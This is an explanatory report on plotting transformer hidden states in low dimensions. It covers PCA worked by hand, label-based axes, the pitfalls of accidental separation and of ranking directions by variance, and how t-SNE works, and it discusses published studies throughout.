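# Low-dimensional projections of transformer hidden states: choosing layers, tokens and accompanying data

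## What a hidden state is and what a projection of it shows

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers that it revises many times before making a prediction. A hidden state is the list for one token at one stage. It has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 4,096 in LLaMA-7B (Meta, 2023).

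Researchers cannot directly plot a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, so to see how a model organises what it processes, they compute two or three coordinates from each hidden state and plot those. This report calls the map from hidden states to these coordinates a projection, whether it is linear or nonlinear. The three most common methods are principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbouring points close together.

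### From a sentence to next-token probabilities

GPT-2 and LLaMa are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. GPT-2 splits "The cat sat on the" into five tokens, one per word, numbered from 0 to 4. It splits rarer words into several tokens. Each token's hidden state starts as its embedding, a vector looked up in a learned table. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position, so that the network can use word order. LLaMa instead encodes position later, in its attention components.

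The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, all built alike. A block has an attention component, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. Both receive a rescaled copy of the hidden states and add their output to the original. If h is the hidden state of a token on entering the block, then

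h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

where Attention also draws on the states of the earlier tokens. With three dimensions instead of 768, a token might enter at (1.0, 0.2, −0.5). Attention adds (0.3, 0.0, 0.1), the MLP adds (−0.1, 0.5, 0.0), and the token leaves at (1.2, 0.7, −0.4). The running sum is the residual stream. Since every component adds to the same stream, the state after block 3 and the state after block 9 have the same number of dimensions and share one space, so a single plot can hold both.

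Information flows only forwards along the sentence, so the hidden states of "The cat sat" are the same whatever words follow, and the state at position 0 depends only on the first token.

After the last block, the model rescales the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "mat", "floor" and "moon", with logits 5, 3 and 1, the exponentials would be 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model does this at every position, so the state at "cat" also gives a prediction for the word after "cat".

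### The recorded data as an array

Every hidden state has an address: which text, which layer, which token position. Record them all and the result is an array with four axes,

H[text, layer, position, dimension].

Recording hidden states for the cat sentence once per block in a 12-block model gives an array of 1 × 12 × 5 = 60 hidden states. Each has 768 dimensions, so the array holds 46,080 numbers. A block has several points where a vector can be recorded, called capture points, so each entry on the layer axis has to identify both the block and the capture point.

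A slice is a choice of texts, layers and token positions. It keeps every dimension of the hidden states, because the projection reduces those. One slice might take block 6 at the last position of a thousand texts, and a plot of it can show how the texts differ. Another might take one token of one text at every layer, and a plot of it can show only how that token's state changes with depth. The same array and projection method can therefore produce unrelated plots, depending on the slice. The projection can also be computed from one set of hidden states, called the fit set, and used to plot another.

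Early viewers for transformers worked with small parts of this array. *ExBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) was made for BERT, a 2018 Google model in which each token can also draw on later ones. When a user picked a token, the tool found the 50 most similar vectors in an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz* and counted their parts of speech, without making a projection. In one example, the word "escape" was hidden from the model, and the matches pointed firmly to a verb only from layer 6 onward.

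van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, did project. They took a question with its accompanying passage, plotted every token after each block, and coloured it by its role: question, supporting fact, other context or predicted answer. They reported four phases, from clusters by topic in the early layers to an answer that stands apart from everything else in the last. They fitted PCA afresh for each sample and each layer, though, so the axes change from one picture to the next. Distances within a picture can be compared; a token's jump between two pictures may come from the axes alone.

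*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) uses a much larger slice. Its pipeline runs texts through a model, records the vectors at six points in every block, and saves them with labels for later selection and projection. The texts come from PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. GPT-2 received 128 texts of 1,024 tokens and LLaMa-7B received 64 of 2,048, the longest inputs each model accepts. Each dataset covers 131,072 token positions. The pipeline can also run single vocabulary tokens through a model without context.

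For LLaMa, they put the model's usual start marker before each text and used PCA to reduce the vectors from 4,096 to 512 dimensions before making any plots. They measured vector lengths using all 4,096 dimensions. They kept the GPT-2 vectors at full width.

One of their slices, for example, compares what attention and MLP components add to the residual stream. It covers LLaMa's blocks 6 to 27, with two outputs per block, at every position except the initial one. That gives 22 × 2 × 2,047 = 90,068 hidden states per text, or about 5.8 million over 64 texts. For the UMAP version, they fitted UMAP to 100,000 of these, drawn at random, and plotted a different 500,000.

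Ning and colleagues name their model as GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but number its blocks from 0 to 11 and define blocks 2 to 8 as intermediate. A GPT-2 of that size has 36 blocks and 1,280 dimensions, as in the copy of that architecture that ulmentflam retrained in *GPT-2 774M (fp8), trained from scratch on FineWeb with llm.mojo*. Twelve blocks fit the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 768 dimensions. The version on ICLR Blogposts has the same mismatch. The block numbers look like the better guide, since the choice of intermediate blocks depends on them, but anyone repeating the work would need to confirm the model first. This matters because block 8 is two thirds of the way through the smaller model but less than a quarter of the way through the larger one.

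### What two dimensions cannot hold

Some loss is unavoidable whichever projection method is used. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another; in d dimensions, the limit is d + 1. Four hidden states can therefore be equally far apart in 768 dimensions, but not in a two-dimensional plot. The least distorted arrangement there is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides, so a reader would see two of the six pairs as farther apart than the other four.

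Points that are far apart in the model can land close together in a plot, and this problem grows with the number of points. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, consider n random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 and any map that sends them into a disc of radius B. Almost every point lands close to another point that was at least 0.2 away on the sphere, where "close" means within a distance that shrinks roughly like B/√n. This happens because the disc gets crowded. Ten thousand points spread evenly over a disc are each about a hundredth of its radius from their nearest neighbour, while random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart. Closeness in the plot is therefore weak evidence of closeness in the model, at least for data spread out like this.

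Even a plot that preserves only which points are neighbours, and not the distances between them, can need many dimensions. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents a dataset of n points as a graph, with a line between each pair of neighbours. It requires a layout in which neighbours lie closer than some radius r and all other pairs lie at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover the graph by joining every pair closer than r. For all but a tiny fraction of possible graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of n, even in very permissive kinds of space. In ordinary Euclidean space with α = 1, it grows in proportion to n.

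The theorem counts every possible way of joining n points, and most of the resulting graphs resemble no real dataset. Snoeck and colleagues note that chains, rings and fully connected groups fit in a fixed, small number of dimensions. Sparse graphs in which each point has the same number of neighbours are closer to what a plotting method works with. They too typically need more dimensions as n grows, though slightly fewer than most graphs do. How much a particular slice of hidden states loses in projection therefore has to be measured.

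In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of the field, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into 768-dimensional vectors. The first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance, compared with about 49% for two datasets of gene activity in cells, which the reviewers had already reduced to 50 components. The PCA plot of the Wikipedia vectors showed no clear structure, while t-SNE and UMAP plots showed clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. Each vector represents a whole paragraph, so the 6.6% figure cannot be assumed to hold for single tokens at a chosen layer.

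### What the plots are for, and whether they mislead

de Bodt and colleagues distinguish two uses. When a researcher explores data, a projection works like a microscope: it can reveal something nobody thought to look for, and so it generates hypotheses. Their own examples include a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and the everyday discovery of duplicated samples or wrong labels. When a researcher presents results, the projection works like a map. Few readers download a dataset, but many will look at a figure and notice structure that the text passes over. For neither use do they let the picture stand as proof. A hypothesis from a plot needs a separate test on the data.

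*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* is one example of that next step in language-model research. It treats circles, lines and clusters as competing hypotheses about how a model represents time, and scores them against each other.

Critics think that even the exploratory use does harm. The best-known criticism is *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023). In that field, each point is a cell and the dimensions are the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in t-SNE and UMAP plots. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was above 0.7. That corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They concluded that such plots are "counter-productive" for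 exploration.

They also argue that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That seems too high for a minimum, because it matches a standard formula, 8 ln(n)/0.2², for how many dimensions are always enough. A particular dataset may need far fewer. The measured loss of neighbours doesn't depend on this number.

In their most quoted argument, they trained a network to force the data into the outline of an elephant. By two measures of how well a plot preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores and then tested whether a cell's 10 nearest neighbours in the plot belong to the same cell type. Classifying cells by their neighbours in the plot gave the right type more than 90%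 of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for PCA and the elephant. They too found that most exact neighbours were lost, with under 40% surviving in every plot.

So the two camps largely agree on what happens to the data. The individual neighbours change and the neighbourhood stays roughly right. Whether that is good enough depends on the claim someone wants to make from the plot, and for a claim such as "these two groups are separate" Lause and colleagues have the better of it. For a claim about how far apart the groups are, Chari and Pachter do. (Kobak is also an author of the review by de Bodt and colleagues, which is therefore not a neutral referee.)

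One weakness of the defence is that the cell types came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. To address this, Lause and colleagues used a simulated dataset with known classes and got the same ranking. Checking is easier with hidden states because the layer, position and token behind each point are known exactly. A researcher can compare a visible grouping with these labels, which were not derived from the geometry.

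## Principal component analysis and other linear projections

A linear projection turns a hidden state into a coordinate by multiplying each dimension by a weight and adding up the results. With two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, a state h is plotted at (w₁ · h, w₂ · h). The same weights apply to every state, so an axis means the same thing everywhere in the plot. Linear methods differ only in how they choose the weights. PCA computes them only from how the states spread out.

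Karl Pearson published PCA in 1901. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues found is from 1960 and shows shell measurements of 48 turtles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes an early use of PCA on hidden states, in which Jeffrey Elman followed a small recurrent network in 1991 as it read sentences word by word.

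### Computing the components by hand

This example uses four hidden states, A to D, with three dimensions each. The last three columns of the table contain the results of the steps below.

| State | Original | Centred | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, −4, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | 2.83 | 2 |
| B | (6, −2, −2) | (1, 3, −2) | 2.83 | −2 |
| C | (2, −6, 2) | (−3, −1, 2) | −2.83 | 2 |
| D | (4, −8, −2) | (−1, −3, −2) | −2.83 | −2 |

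The first step is to centre the states by subtracting their average, μ = (5, −5, 0), from each one, so that the new average is zero.

Next comes the covariance matrix S, which describes how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Its entry for dimensions i and j is the average, over all states, of the centred value in i times the centred value in j. For dimension 1 with itself, that is (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5. For dimension 1 with dimension 2, it is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The whole matrix is:

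| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim. 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Dim. 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Dim. 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

(Many programs divide by n − 1 = 3 instead of n = 4. This raises every entry by the same factor and leaves the plot as it was.)

The variance of the states along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀSv, and PC1 is the direction that makes this as large as possible. PC1 is an eigenvector of S, meaning that S stretches it without turning it, so Sv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. Here (1, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with λ = 8, because S maps it to (8, 8, 0). The vectors (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) are also eigenvectors, with λ = 4 and λ = 2.

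A state's coordinates are the dot products of its centred vector with the eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1. State A has coordinates (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 on PC1 and 2 on PC2. The four states form a rectangle in this projection.

The three eigenvalues add up to 14, as do the variances of the original dimensions (5 + 5 + 4). PC1 therefore explains 8/14 = 57% of the variance and PC2 another 29%, so the plot keeps 86%, the most that any linear projection to two dimensions can keep.

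PCA only removes part of the difference between two points, so they can't be farther apart in the plot than in the data that went into it. A and B, for example, are √24 = 4.90 apart in the original three dimensions and 4 apart in the plot. A gap in a PCA plot therefore also exists in the data, but groups that overlap in the plot may be separated along a dropped dimension.

The sign of each axis is arbitrary, since projections onto v and −v have the same variance. Two runs can therefore give mirror-image plots, and a reader may mistake the flip for a change in the model. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents software for changing a model's behaviour through its hidden states, fixes the sign with labelled examples, reversing the axis if the positive ones score lower on average than the negative ones. When two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, a small change in the data can also rotate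 them within their plane.

### Centring, length and scale

Ning and colleagues leave out centring so that the plot's origin stays the model's zero vector. PC1 is then the direction along which the states' projections have the greatest mean square, rather than the greatest variance, so a shared offset from zero counts as much as a difference between states.

In the worked example, the average (5, −5, 0) has a squared length of 50 and points along (1, −1, 0). Skipping the centring raises that direction's eigenvalue from 2 to 52 and leaves the other two at 8 and 4, so the direction in which the states vary least becomes the first axis and the old PC2 drops out of the plot. A program would report that the new first axis holds 52/64 = 81% of the total, but this is a share of squared length, and the axis still holds only 2/14 = 14% of the variance.

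Keeping the origin makes most sense for vectors with a meaningful zero. For example, an attention or MLP component that outputs zero leaves the residual stream unchanged. When hidden states all sit far from zero in roughly the same direction, much of one axis in an uncentred plot shows only what they have in common.

Another option is to divide each hidden state by its length, keeping only its direction, so that the states (1, 2) and (10, 20) coincide. Ning and colleagues do this when they plot many layers together, because vectors from later layers are longer and would otherwise dominate the plot. In their plots of token positions, the scaling made little difference for GPT-2 and gave slightly clearer pictures for LLaMa. It also let them include the initial token, whose massive activations would have squeezed all the other points together. Attention and MLP outputs separate in their plots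 with or without the scaling, so a difference in length cannot fully explain the separation.

When hidden states are scaled to unit length and projected with an uncentred PCA, a point's squared distance from the origin is the share of that state's squared length that lies in the plotted plane. A point 0.3 from the origin has only 9% of its squared length in that plane, so its position reveals little about the state.

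Standardising divides each dimension by its standard deviation across the fit set, so each has a variance of 1. This makes little difference in the worked example, where the shares of variance move from 57%, 29% and 14% to 53%, 33% and 13%. But if dimension 3 were ten times larger, its variance would be 400 out of a total of 410, and without standardising, PC1 would show that dimension and almost nothing else. Variance can be this concentrated in real models. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a study of which parts of a transformer can safely be compressed, reports that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream after block 3.

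Standardising lets the other 766 dimensions influence the projection, but a dimension that holds only noise then counts as much as any other. It also changes the distances between points from those in the model. Statisticians usually standardise because their variables, such as income and height, have different units. The dimensions of a hidden state have no units, so the reason to standardise them is to keep the few extreme dimensions from dominating the projection. Removing those dimensions would also do this.

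### Components after the second

Researchers can plot more components than PC1 and PC2. Ning and colleagues computed six components and plotted every pair in a grid of 15 plots. To isolate the effect of token position, they first averaged the states over all texts and all intermediate blocks, leaving one vector per position.

In GPT-2, the positions trace a clear pattern in all 15 plots. In LLaMa, plots of early components show a long tail of initial positions running into a dense cloud, and plots of later components show only a shapeless cloud. Ning and colleagues infer that position occupies many dimensions in GPT-2 and few in LLaMa. This fits GPT-2's use of learned position vectors. The shape of the curves is weaker evidence than their presence, because PCA produces smooth waves from many kinds of ordered data, including random walks. Averaging also removes all differences between texts,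 so these six components may hold only a small part of the variance in the original states.

The number of principal components needed to recover information from hidden states depends on the layer. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences produced by a hidden Markov model, a random process with an internal state that an observer can only infer. At each position, the correct inference is a probability for each possible internal state. The study tried to recover these probabilities from the first k principal components of the models' hidden states. Accuracy levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 components. With few components, accuracy was worst in the middle layers, where the information was spread over many directions, and better in early and late layers. A two-dimensional plot of a middle layer could therefore miss most of this information even though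 the hidden states contain it.

### Fitting on one set and plotting another

Once PCA has run, its result is a formula that applies to any hidden state of the same size:

z = Vᵀ(h − μ)

Here the columns of V are the chosen eigenvectors and μ is the mean, both computed from the fit set. This lets researchers compare conditions on the same axes. Ning and colleagues recommend it for ablation studies, in which a researcher disables part of a model and looks for small changes. They also keep the axis limits fixed between plots.

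New states may differ from the fit set in directions that the axes leave out, and the plot will not show those differences. For example, a fifth state, E = (15, −15, 0), becomes (10, −10, 0) after centring, and both its coordinates on the plot of A to D are 0. E therefore lands in the middle of the rectangle, although it is 14.1 away from the average and none of the original four is farther than 3.74. A simple safeguard is to compute, for each plotted state, the length of the part that the projection dropped. The explained variance also needs recomputing on the plotted states, because the figure from the fit set no longer applies.

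Ning and colleagues use a milder version of this for their plots of layers. They fit PCA to all the individual states, then average over texts or positions and project the averages. Because the projection is linear, the projected average equals the average of the projected states. Each dot is therefore the centre of a cloud of states, and the plot doesn't show how wide the cloud is or whether it overlaps its neighbours.

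To see how two sets of vectors differ, a researcher can fit one PCA to both. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, do this with a model that answers questions about images. They train it to reason partly in hidden states instead of words, so that for a few steps the model takes its own last-layer state as the next input. They then fit one PCA to the last-layer states of the original model, the last-layer states of the trained model, and the model's vocabulary embeddings. They plot the path of the trained model's states on the resulting plane, from the reasoning steps to the answer.

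In a joint fit, the distance between sets adds to the variance. If a set makes up a share p of the fit and its centre lies a distance Δ from the centre of the rest, it adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. Two equal sets with centres 10 apart add 25. If the variance inside each set is around 1 in every direction, PC1 will run from one set to the other. A set that makes up 1% of the fit adds about 1 and may not show up at all. The vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 model that Cui and colleagues build on has over 150,000 entries, so unless they collected a comparable number of hidden states, the embeddings had a large influence on the axes. Drawing equal numbers from each set avoids this imbalance.

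Cui and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones, LVR and Monet, and find that the reasoning states of both are visibly separated from the original model's. They argue that this separation makes the states less compatible with what the model learned in pretraining and "partly explains their degraded performance". The gap is probably real, since PCA cannot create one. The link to performance is less clear, because both methods beat the original model on V*, a test of finding details in images. LVR scores 80.6 and Monet 81.9, compared with 76.65 for the original model and 83.75 for the new method. States can evidently move away from the original ones and still help. Where the plot shows states staying close to the original model's, they might still differ in a direction that PCA dropped, as E does.

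### Axes chosen with labels

PCA may miss a distinction that the researcher already knows about, such as whether a statement is true or which language a text is in. With labels, the distinction itself can define an axis. The simplest way is to subtract one class average from the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

This ignores how the states scatter within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for it by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, S_W:

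w = S_W⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Suppose two classes of equal size have means that differ by (2, 1), and that the variance within each class is 4 in dimension 1 and 0.25 in dimension 2. Along the difference of means, the class means lie 1.2 within-class standard deviations apart. LDA gives the axis (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which gives much more weight to the low-variance second dimension and separates the means by 2.2 standard deviations. PC1 points almost entirely along the high-variance first dimension and separates them by only 1.1.

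A linear probe learns its axis from labeled states. It computes a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), from each state h, and training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The trained w is the axis.

Labelled examples sometimes come in pairs, such as the same request with a helpful answer and with a refusal. *EasySteer* includes two ways of applying PCA to such data. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, and the other takes the difference between the members. Both give the same axis if the differences are not centred. Standard PCA does centre them, which removes the shift that all pairs share and leaves only how the pairs differ from one another. This is usually not what the researcher wants.

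Each of these methods gives only one axis for two classes, so a two-dimensional plot needs a second axis from another source. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the direction of a true/false probe as the horizontal axis and the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to it as the vertical axis. Across nine tasks, at layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 7.5% of the variance on average and the vertical direction for 26.9%. In one task the truth direction accounted for only 0.49%, so a PCA plot of those states would almost certainly have hidden it. Reporting both percentages beside the plot, as this study does, shows readers that the horizontal axis was chosen deliberately.

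Labels can also be numbers or dates, and then a researcher may have a shape in mind as well as a direction. Classical multidimensional scaling arranges points so that their distances match a given table, and with ordinary straight-line distances it produces the same layout as PCA. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* replaces the measured distances with ones computed from the labels. It looks for a linear map W that minimises

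Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of states x with labels y. The function d encodes the hypothesis. For calendar dates scaled from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), a line would use d = |yᵢ − yⱼ|, which puts the two ends of the year farthest apart. A circle uses the straight-line distance between points on its rim, 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|. That is 2 for dates half a year apart and 0 for the first and last day of the year. Of seven such functions, the one whose distances W reproduces best wins. For dates in short stories about three people, the method found a clear circle where PCA did not.

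### Labels that separate by accident

A plot with label-based axes can show two cleanly separated groups even when the labels mean nothing. For example, if coin tosses assign labels of +1 and −1 to 100 hidden states of 768 dimensions, an axis w that puts every state exactly on its label must satisfy 100 equations, w · hᵢ = yᵢ, with 768 unknown weights. A solution exists whenever the states are linearly independent. The plot then shows two perfectly tight groups, however the coins landed.

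With an added constant b, this works for up to 769 states. More data removes the problem only gradually. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that half of all possible labellings are still separable at twice that number, 1,538. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the figures are 4,097 and 8,194, more than many labelled datasets contain.

The difference of means involves no training but has a milder form of the same weakness. The means of two random groups differ slightly in each dimension, and these differences add up over many dimensions. If n states spread evenly in d dimensions and half of them receive each label at random, the two groups will be about 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart along the line through their means. For 100 states in 768 dimensions that is 5.5 standard deviations, which would look like a very strong result. Hidden states do not spread evenly, so the gap is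 smaller in practice, but it may still be large. With fewer states than dimensions, LDA also needs an adjustment to run at all, because S_W has no inverse.

Accidental separation disappears when the axis is computed from some of the states and only the others are plotted, because chance differences in the first set do not recur in the second. The study of calendar dates fits W to half the states and measures how far the projected distances depart from the intended ones on the rest. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how much separation to expect from chance.

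### Variance and importance

PCA ranks directions by variance, which is not necessarily a ranking of their importance to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the two match in networks trained on tasks they had designed. They trained a four-layer MLP to report two facts about lists of 32 binary numbers. The easy fact was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reported both perfectly on a separate test set, and neither mattered more than the other because each had its own output.

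*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same work, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for around 5%. A plot of PC1 and PC2 shows two clusters that follow the easy feature and no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it did no better than chance on the hard one unless they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components. t-SNE did somewhat better with one easy feature, but with several it also failed to show the hard one.

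They also checked that the network used the low-variance direction. Adding or subtracting the average difference between "odd" and "even" states flipped the answer about the sum for every input and did not change the other answer. The shift needed was smaller than for the easy feature.

Simple features take up more variance than complicated ones partly because networks learn them first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a complicated feature can be computed in more ways. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" from several different intermediate steps, and using a mixture of them spreads the variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

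Transformers showed similar biases just before the output, where simpler features and those reported earlier in the sequence had more variance. But in one set of transformers, sentence structure dominated the encoder, the part that reads the input. In some image networks, shape had more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. PC1 therefore does not always show the simplest feature. These networks were also small and had a handful of separate outputs, unlike a language model, which predicts one token at a time.

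The evidence that high-variance directions matter most in language models is mixed. *Variance Is Not Importance* found that keeping eight dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441, meaning the model was as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from 3,441 equally likely ones. In Mistral, another language model, the paper found a 4% overlap between the top 128 principal components and the 128 directions in block 15 that best predict the output of block 31. Two random sets of 128 directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so variance was almost no guide to which directions mattered later.

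The explanation given there is less convincing. It defines importance as variance times sensitivity (how strongly the output reacts to a change in a direction). It reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in all of GPT-2's dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance should be as concentrated as variance is. A more likely reason for the damage is that a few extreme values, many of them at the initial token, produce most of the variance, while the differences among ordinary tokens lie in other directions.

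*From Stories to Features* (2026) perturbed hidden states along about 1,000 directions per block and measured how much each MLP shrank the perturbation. Perturbations tended to be better preserved along directions in which the states naturally vary more, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88 depending on the block. At block 22, perturbations along principal components and directions for known concepts shrank little, while those along random directions shrank about four times as much. This is a reason to prefer principal components to random axes, but a perturbation that survives one MLP doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer.

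A high-variance direction may affect something other than what the researcher wants to study. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at certain layers mostly changed the format of the response. The model answered directly, and the content was largely unchanged. The second and third components had more to do with drawing a conclusion from the reasoning. A plot of PC1 against PC2 at such a layer would therefore show response format along PC1, the axis with the most variance.

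In benchmarks, PCA mostly does worse than other methods of finding meaningful directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 144 training examples per concept. One task was to detect whether a passage contains the concept. The score was the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

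| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA, first component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Steering is tested by adding the direction to the hidden states and judging whether the model then writes about the concept fluently and to the point. The probe detects concepts almost perfectly but steers slightly worse than PCA, so a label-based axis that separates the classes does not necessarily steer the model well.

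Wu and colleagues fitted PCA only to passages that contain the concept. This could have disadvantaged PCA in the comparison, because centring these passages removes whatever they have in common, quite possibly including the concept itself. But fitting it to all the passages made no significant difference. With one component and no labels, PCA finds whatever varies most in the text, which is rarely the concept of interest.

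Barez and colleagues draw on these results to recommend PCA mainly as a baseline and for small-scale settings. They object that PCA assumes that variance tracks the features of interest and that those features are orthogonal, when in practice features correlate and overlap. They also point out that PCA sometimes beats sparse autoencoders at locating where a model stores particular information.

That finding comes from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that swaps part of a hidden state for the same part from another input and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. On easy science questions in Gemma 2, when the swapped part was supposed to hold the answer, the swap worked 78% of the time with principal components, 70% with sparse autoencoders and 82% with the original, untransformed dimensions. A trained selector could pick any of the components in these tests, so the result shows that the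 information was somewhere among them, but not that it was in PC1 and PC2.

PCA did much worse on a multiple-choice task with only about 100 examples, scoring 57% in Gemma 2 against 84% for the original dimensions. *MIB* attributes this to the small amount of data. After centring, n states can produce at most n − 1 components, so 100 states give far fewer components than the model has dimensions. But the gap depended largely on the layer. In Gemma 2's best layer, PCA reached 96% and the original dimensions 99%.

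## t-SNE, UMAP and other methods that preserve neighbourhoods

PCA can plot groups on top of each other when the directions that separate them hold little variance. t-SNE and UMAP avoid this by not using fixed axes. They find which hidden states are near neighbours in the full space, then move points around a plane until most near neighbours sit close together. Each point's position depends on all the others, so its coordinates can't be calculated from its hidden state with a fixed set of weights.

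### How t-SNE places the points

The name stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, developed it from an older method, SNE. It begins by turning distances into probabilities, known as affinities. For a state xᵢ, the affinity to another state xⱼ is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

where k runs over every state except i. Suppose there are only three states, and B lies at squared distance 1 from A while C lies at squared distance 4. With σ = 1 the two exponentials are 0.607 and 0.135, so A's affinities are 0.82 to B and 0.18 to C.

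The width σᵢ controls how far a state's neighbourhood reaches. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have. The program adjusts σᵢ for each state until 2^H equals the chosen value, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of that state's affinities. A state in a sparse region therefore ends up with a larger σᵢ than one in a dense region. In the example, H is 0.69 bits, so A has a perplexity of 1.6. Four equally close neighbours would give a perplexity of exactly 4. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe values from 5 to 50 as typical.

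The affinities of a pair can differ in the two directions, so t-SNE combines them:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

For any one state, these values add up to at least 1/(2n), so even a very isolated state keeps some affinity to other states.

On the plane, where the points have positions y, t-SNE computes similarities with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. This is the t-distribution of the name. SNE used exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), which falls much faster, and its points tended to crowd into the middle. To give a pair one hundredth of the maximum similarity before normalisation, SNE has to place the points 2.1 units apart and t-SNE 9.9. This makes room for moderately distant states. It also means that some of the empty space in a t-SNE plot comes from the choice of curve.

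Finally, t-SNE looks for the positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalises separating neighbours more heavily than placing distant points close together. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which are neighbours that the plot has separated, adds 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 adds −0.023. This second pair is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must sum to 1 and too much similarity for one pair leaves too little for others.

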